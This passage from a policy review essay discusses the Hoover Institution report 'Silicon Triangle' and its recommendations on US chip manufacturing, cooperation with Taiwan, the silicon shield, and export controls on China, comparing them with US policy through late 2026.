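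A fab that opens four years late because of a review is about two generations behind, but the gap grows only if later upgrades need new reviews too. Ford has some evidence that permits can cause such repeated delays. Oregon lets a plant change its equipment without a new review as long as total emissions stay under a limit, and Intel says this has saved it hundreds of working days. In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many subsidized fabs from federal environmental review, including those under construction by the end of that year.

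Taxes and permits account for only part of the cost difference. TSMC's management expected its Arizona fabs to cost about 50 percent more to run than those in Taiwan, with perhaps half of the extra cost due to a lack of nearby suppliers, spare parts, service companies and experienced workers. That half will remain until more of the industry moves to Arizona.

The group therefore wants states to help chip clusters grow. Ford describes how Texas communities offered Samsung property tax relief worth about $468 million over thirty years, plus $314 million from the local school district. He thinks this competition between states is mostly healthy. It may be, but once a company has decided to build in the United States, competing offers mostly affect which state gets the fab and how much tax revenue that state gives up.

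### Workers, research and industrial policy

The H-1B visa lets companies hire foreign professionals, and Congress caps new visas for most employers at a combined 85,000 a year. The group recommends lifting this cap for every international student who completes a graduate degree in science or engineering at an accredited American university. About two-thirds of graduates in chip-related fields come from abroad, and Ford expects training enough Americans to take at least a decade. The House included a similar exemption for green cards in its version of the chip bill, but the Senate rejected it.

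Policy has since become more restrictive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, initially for one year. Officials later said the fee did not apply to students already in the country who switch to an H-1B, so it largely spared the graduates the group wanted to keep. Those graduates still have to get a visa under the cap.

The group recommends training technicians, who hold most jobs in a fab, through local community colleges and apprenticeships. It opposes large federal training programs because of their poor record. It also wants to keep noncompete agreements for advanced technology workers, so that TSMC or Samsung can send experts to the United States without worrying that a rival will hire them. Noncompetes may work against the group's hopes for clusters, since one benefit of a cluster is that experienced people can move between companies. Silicon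 Valley, for example, developed in California, which has long refused to enforce most noncompetes.

*Silicon Triangle* recommends more federal money for applied research. It also recommends that the new National Semiconductor Technology Center help start-ups, which need about $30 million to prove a new chip design and another $100 million or more to reach volume production. The center would give them access to a network of facilities instead of building one large site. The Biden administration set up a nonprofit, Natcast, to run the center. In August 2025 the Commerce Department declared the agreement with Natcast invalid and moved to take back $7.4 billion.

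The editors acknowledge that industrial policy could do more harm than good, but some members wanted a more ambitious version anyway. Most thought the government should lower barriers to innovation and manufacturing, and should not use chip policy to pursue other social or political goals. Even this more cautious majority supported grants, tax credits, pay incentives and more research funding, so members disagreed mostly about how far the government should go.

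### Cooperation with Taiwan

The editors call semiconductors a "unique platform" for closer ties with Taiwan. They suggest that TSMC, the chip designer MediaTek and others join the National Semiconductor Technology Center, and that the center work with Taiwan's public research institutes on new technology and on joint exercises simulating a supply crisis. The fight over Natcast has therefore weakened the American side of this plan. Templeman and Mastro, writing in the same report, also want more student exchanges. The number of Taiwanese students at American universities fell from about 28,000 in 2001 to 20,000 in 2021, even though an earlier generation of them had helped build Taiwan's chip industry.

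The group wants a full free-trade agreement with Taiwan. Templeman and Mastro say it would lower tariffs and also help deter conflict by showing American commitment to an island that few countries recognize. They note that President Tsai had already hurt herself politically by lifting a ban on some American pork. In June 2023 the two sides signed a first agreement, which covered matters such as customs procedures but did not change tariffs.

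The next deal was quite different from what the group had in mind. In 2025 the Trump administration put a 20 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods. In January 2026 it agreed to lower the tariff to 15 percent, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States.

Tax relief has also been slow. Taiwanese employees whom TSMC sends to Arizona can owe income tax in both places. The United States has tax agreements with 37 other jurisdictions, but a normal treaty with Taiwan is awkward because the United States doesn't recognize Taiwan as a state. Congress could change American tax law instead, and in January 2025 the House passed a bill to do so, which then went to the Senate.

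The group also worries about Taiwan's electricity supply. Templeman and Mastro report that TSMC used nearly 10 percent of the island's power in 2022, while the editors' conclusion gives 5 percent. Taiwan keeps about forty days' supply of coal but only eight to ten days' of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. The group recommends technical cooperation with the US Department of Energy, and Templeman and Mastro suggest that Taiwan may have to reconsider closing its nuclear plants. Taiwan shut down its last reactor in May 2025.

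Finally, *Silicon Triangle* recommends that Taiwan manufacture American-designed weapons. US arms makers have backlogs of several years, and Taiwan has the electronics and precision manufacturing to make large numbers of small, mobile weapons itself. The main obstacle is American rules on sharing military technology, so the editors propose a joint industry group to address them. In a sign of some progress, Taiwan's state weapons developer displayed a low-cost missile in September 2025 that it plans to make locally with the American company Anduril.

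### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe the chip industry protects them, an idea known as the silicon shield. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has called the industry "a holy mountain range protecting the country". The reasoning is that China would not risk destroying a supply it depends on, and that the United States would have to defend its own supply. Templeman and Mastro give some evidence for this view. More than 90 percent of the chips China uses are imported or made by foreign companies, and the United States has used force in the past to protect its access to oil.

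The working group generally rejected the idea. The editors argue that China's leaders want Taiwan for political and strategic reasons, and that gaining or losing chips would not weigh heavily in a decision to attack. Templeman and Mastro add that an invader would gain little from the fabs, because foreign suppliers could stop servicing the machines, the best engineers might leave, and customers might not trust a TSMC under Chinese control. The editors conclude that building fabs in the United States does not weaken deterrence, and that closer business ties strengthen it.

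Silicon Triangle's argument is weaker on how the United States would behave. The report says that Washington should defend Taiwan because of shared values and regional security, whatever happens to the chip supply. It proposes judging domestic chip policy by whether access to Taiwan's chips is still a significant factor in the decision to defend the island. For someone who believes in the silicon shield, success on this test would remove a reason for the United States to defend Taiwan, which is the danger that Senator Sullivan raised at the launch.

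The editors' view that chips matter little to Beijing is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to use China's dependence on foreign chip technology to deter it from attacking Taiwan. The deterrent might still work if a cutoff by all the allies would hurt China far more than losing Taiwan's fabs.

The group advised the United States to pair any request that companies diversify with a strong commitment to help defend Taiwan, as Sullivan also wanted. In 2025 the Trump administration did nearly the opposite. According to Lomberg's *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* (2025), it pressed Taiwan to move half its chip production to the United States or risk losing American military protection. Taiwan's government rejected the idea of an even split. Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025), an opinion article, raises the concern that Washington wanted TSMC to train American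 workers and hand over its know-how as well as build factories.

TSMC has kept expanding its American plans, and on 4 December 2026 it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reported that an additional $100 billion would bring the total investment to $365 billion. A day later, however, Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) gave the earlier figure of $265 billion.

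Supporters of the shield disagree about how much this matters. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) predicts that the shield will hold for the rest of the decade because Taiwan is keeping its technological lead, and that the danger will come from later American attempts to erode that lead. This seems about right for the next few years, because TSMC's Arizona fabs are far behind its best ones in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by giving the United States a larger interest in Taiwan's security.

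According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, the United States could also weaken the shield if it cut off China's supply of AI chips completely, because this could push China to become self-reliant. China would then have less to lose if a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs.

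## What does the report recommend toward China, and where did its authors disagree?

*Silicon Triangle* recommends restricting China's chip industry for two reasons. It warns that subsidized Chinese companies could flood the world market with cheap chips, drive out competitors and leave the United States dependent on Chinese supply. It also argues that China should stay dependent on foreign chip technology, so that it has more to lose if it attacks Taiwan or coerces other countries.

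A tariff on Chinese chips would help with the first aim but would not keep China dependent. A ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China could help with both.

The concluding chapter of the Hoover Institution's report presents the China proposals as points on a "sliding scale". The United States and its allies would tighten restrictions if China became more aggressive, and could loosen them if it didn't. The editors don't specify which Chinese actions would trigger which measures. This gives the allies flexibility but weakens the deterrent, because Chinese leaders can't tell what penalty a particular action would bring.

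### Which proposals had support

Every member favored some export controls to protect American technology. Some wanted strong controls on critical new technologies in general. Others wanted to control only technologies that are hard to copy or directly related to security, because a ban on something China can copy only costs American companies sales.

For several proposals the editors note no disagreement, which under their own rules implies broad consensus:

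| Proposal | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Better coordination of export controls with allies | Broad |
| More staff and better data for the office that runs US controls | No dissent noted |
| Wider ban on Chinese chips in government purchasing | No dissent noted |
| Foreign direct product rule for affiliates of companies already under it, and for Chinese toolmakers | No dissent noted |
| Ban on selling advanced chips to China | No dissent noted |
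| "More strenuous" allied response to China's chip plans in general | Majority |
| Foreign direct product rule for every company on the Entity List | Some |
| Import restrictions before any proof of dumping | Some |
| Ban on equipment for making 28nm chips | Some |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger reports that BIS sometimes had only two officers in China to check where controlled goods ended up, and that its database could return different results for the same search. BIS asked for about $66 million more for 2023, but by one estimate inflation and costs unrelated to export controls would absorb almost 90 percent of it, leaving roughly $7 million for better controls. Pottinger and the editors want officials to stop trying to identify a product's final user in China and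 to assume that China will divert anything it can.

A defense law for 2023 already limited government purchases of products with chips from the Chinese companies SMIC, YMTC and CXMT. The editors want to extend this law from national security systems to critical infrastructure, and to also cover software, services and minerals.

Applying the foreign direct product rule to the whole Entity List would be a much bigger step. About 50 Chinese companies were under the rule at the end of 2022, while the Entity List had hundreds. Companies in allied countries would bear much of the cost, because they could no longer sell those customers anything made with American technology. The conclusion includes even the supporters' version only as a possible later step.

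### Two models for working with allies

The editors describe the October 2022 controls as essentially unilateral. The United States acted before it had an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, the main alternative suppliers of chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers could still buy parts abroad and assemble the machines themselves. Pottinger cites NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, which had $1.2 billion in sales in 2021 and bought components from American, European and Japanese companies.

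Some members wanted to revive the model of COCOM, an informal Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Senior officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would agree on a goal, such as keeping China from making chips below 16nm, and each country would choose how to carry it out. A larger group of countries, including South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, would discuss supply chains.

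Other members wanted a new organization to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM after the Cold War. Wassenaar includes Russia and gives every member a veto, so after 2022 governments imposed nearly all their export controls on Russia outside it. The new organization would cover many technologies and include Israel and Taiwan.

A small group of countries seems better suited to controlling chip technology than a broad regime, because so few countries make the essential tools. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023 without a new organization of either kind. A broad regime would matter more for technologies with many suppliers, but it would take years to negotiate.

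### Pottinger's case for deterrence

Pottinger calls his policy "constrainment". He would let China keep buying most finished chips but stop it from gaining enough of the market to cut off other countries' supply. Comparing chips to oil, he says the goal is "to prevent China from becoming OPEC".

He thinks this danger is real because President Xi Jinping has openly said he wants other countries' supply chains to depend more on China, to deter anyone who might cut China off. Beijing has also restricted trade with countries including Australia, Norway and South Korea to pressure their governments.

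Pottinger therefore wants to extend the equipment controls from 16nm to 28nm. Chinese fabs make 28nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, many of them from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands could ban sales of these machines to China, or ASML could fill orders from other countries first. Pottinger would also restrict the foreign technicians who keep the machines running.

Pottinger argues that invading Taiwan would be an "act of optimism" by Xi. If China still needed foreign chips and tools, Xi might be less confident that its economy could survive a war. But like the editors, Pottinger doubts that chips would be a primary factor in the decision.

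He only partly answers another problem, which is that a government can't threaten a restriction it has already imposed, so each new control uses up some of the deterrent. Continuing to sell China finished chips preserves some of it, because China would lose those sales in a war. But the risk of losing them also gives China a reason to build its own supply before it attacks.

### Why China lagged, according to Tiffert

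In *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, the historian Tiffert (2023) was much less impressed by China's progress. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan called for the country to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. One industry estimate put the share made by Chinese companies at only 5.9 percent in 2020, or 15.9 percent including foreign-owned fabs in China.

This was despite subsidies that equaled 40 percent of SMIC's revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

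Tiffert gives four main causes:

- **Talent:** only about 14 percent of the 210,000 students who graduated in chip-related subjects in 2020 went into the industry, and 17 percent of SMIC's staff left that year.
- **Market incentives:** local governments preferred to fund proven foreign companies, while Chinese designers used American software and Taiwanese foundries because these were better.
- **Fraud:** officials in Wuhan backed an $18.5 billion fab project whose cofounders included a man with an elementary school education and a false identity. It collapsed before anyone completed a building.
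- **Patronage:** politically connected families and officials competed for state money, and in 2022 the government arrested or investigated several people who had managed its chip policy.

Tiffert expected US controls to have a "devastating" effect in the short to medium term. He thought China might come to lead in the volume of mature chips, but would probably not become broadly self-sufficient in the foreseeable future.

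But his second cause is also an argument against the controls. Chinese companies passed over Chinese tools because they could get better foreign ones, and the controls took away that choice. Tiffert acknowledges that the controls "hand much of the market back to indigenous suppliers". According to the Hoover Institution's summary of an interview with him, the controls could also unintentionally help China become self-sufficient in the long term.

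### Subsidies, dumping and the 28nm dispute

In their chapter on Chinese companies that don't have to make a profit, Daly and Turpin group China's responses to American pressure into five strategies: investing more, finding workarounds, courting US allies, playing for time and shaping the public narrative.

The worry is that China will do with mature chips what it did with solar panels, using state support to let its companies sell at a loss until foreign competitors close. The United States has traditionally imposed ordinary antidumping duties only after the harm has occurred. Individual American companies must also bring the case and risk Chinese retaliation.

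Some members therefore wanted the government to act first by publishing a schedule of import restrictions that would start light, while American and allied companies were still building fabs, and tighten each year. Companies planning a fab would then know it would be protected when it opened.

The 28nm equipment ban goes further. The editors concede that China can already make these chips, but argue that "scale matters". The aim would be to stop China from making so many of them so cheaply that it takes over the market.

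Members disagreed about whether the ban would ruin Western toolmakers. In defense of the ban, the editors say these companies were profitable before Chinese demand surged and had customers waiting elsewhere. Fabs outside China might also order more machines if they no longer feared a glut of Chinese chips. Members also disagreed about whether the ban's purpose was security or protectionism. The editors reply that "what is economic today could become security tomorrow", which is true of many industries and gives little guidance on where restrictions should stop.

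The military argument for protecting mature chips has had some influence. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stewart (2025) cited *Silicon Triangle* on the use of these chips in advanced weapons.

### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

The editors answer the self-reliance objection by arguing that Beijing had already decided to become self-sufficient and that attempts to reassure it had failed. They point out that Chinese fabs were building parallel production lines with foreign and Chinese tools. China's targets date from 2014 and 2015, well before the October 2022 controls.

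This reply shows only that Beijing was already determined. According to Tiffert, Chinese companies had little reason to buy domestic tools until the United States restricted foreign ones.

The evidence since 2023 supports both sides, depending on the product. Six weeks after the report's launch, Huawei released a phone with a 7nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. SMIC has kept improving since then, but slowly. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a newer Huawei processor used an improved SMIC process that was still well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

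The controls have had a clearer effect on the quantity of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall to 2 percent in 2027. Earlier in 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, although its data covered only a fraction of the world's total.

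China has also made some progress on EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if 2030 is right, China would still need to produce the machines in quantity and run them reliably.

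China has done better with memory and mature chips. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1.4 percent in 2021 to about 4 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce forecast in 2023 that China would have a third of the world's mature-chip capacity by 2027. The 28nm ban might have had the most effect on mature chips, but Chinese companies also needed the least foreign help to make them.

The controls seem to have slowed China at the leading edge while giving its toolmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. If those toolmakers catch up, the controls will have delayed China but reduced future US leverage. A few years' delay matters a lot if AI is advancing quickly, but that argument supports controls on AI chips and advanced tools more than controls at 28nm.

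### Lost sales and retaliation

Western toolmakers kept their Chinese customers at first. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024, partly because Chinese fabs bought what they could before the rules tightened. These sales protected ASML's revenue but undermined the goal of limiting China's scale. Later rules could cost toolmakers more. In October 2025 the American toolmaker Applied Materials expected one new rule to reduce its sales by about $600 million over the following year.

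The risk of Chinese retaliation is probably the more serious objection. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told the US Trade Representative that China produces about 98 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some specialized chips. China also has nearly 40 percent of the world's capacity for packaging and testing chips. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024, but suspended the ban the following year.

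In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent company was on the US Entity List. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. The episode supports Pottinger's fear about depending on China for cheap chips, but it also shows that trying to reduce the risk of a cutoff can provoke one.

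### US policy compared with the advice

In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by firms on the Entity List and certain other lists. This was close to the group's proposal on affiliates but went further in one respect, because it applied to the lists in general, not just to companies under the foreign direct product rule. China responded with sweeping new controls on rare earths, and the two governments agreed to a truce.

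BIS suspended the rule that November, after about six weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension of a ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American organizations for the same two months. The United States loosened its controls in return for trade concessions, which somewhat resembles a sliding scale, but the group wanted to tie the controls to China's military and political conduct.

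One US tariff decision resembles the schedule that some members proposed. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded an investigation of China's mature chips under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. It set a new tariff at zero for 18 months and scheduled an increase for June 2027. The Trade Representative didn't announce the later rate, so a company planning a fab couldn't tell how much protection it would get. The new tariff would be added to a 50 percent tariff on Chinese chips that took effect in January 2025.

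The general Section 301 tariffs that began in July 2026 also affect allies, with a 10 percent rate for Taiwan, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路* (2026). In comments for a Section 301 case, Kilcrease and Gertz of the Center for a New American Security argued that China's excess capacity is different in kind from other countries' and that the American response should reflect this. Their view is much closer to the working group's.

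Section 232 lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. In January 2026 the administration used it to impose a 25 percent tariff on some advanced logic chips, but exempted chips for American data centers. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, $143 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

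US policy departs most clearly from the report on Nvidia's sales to China. The editors say the United States should prohibit sales of advanced chips to China, but after a summit with Xi in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an improved version of the H100, which the October 2022 controls had blocked. BIS began reviewing license applications case by case in January 2026. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

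Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips in three months. Kessler expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 chips in all of 2025, so Nvidia's sales probably made a real difference to China's computing power.

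Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. His argument overlaps with Pottinger's, since selling finished chips can keep China dependent. But this approach has a serious drawback, because an AI developer can use an H200 for years after buying it, including for military work. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

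That same month BIS also closed a gap that Pottinger's chapter doesn't discuss, which had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers without importing any. A new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licenses for exports to five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for American companies.
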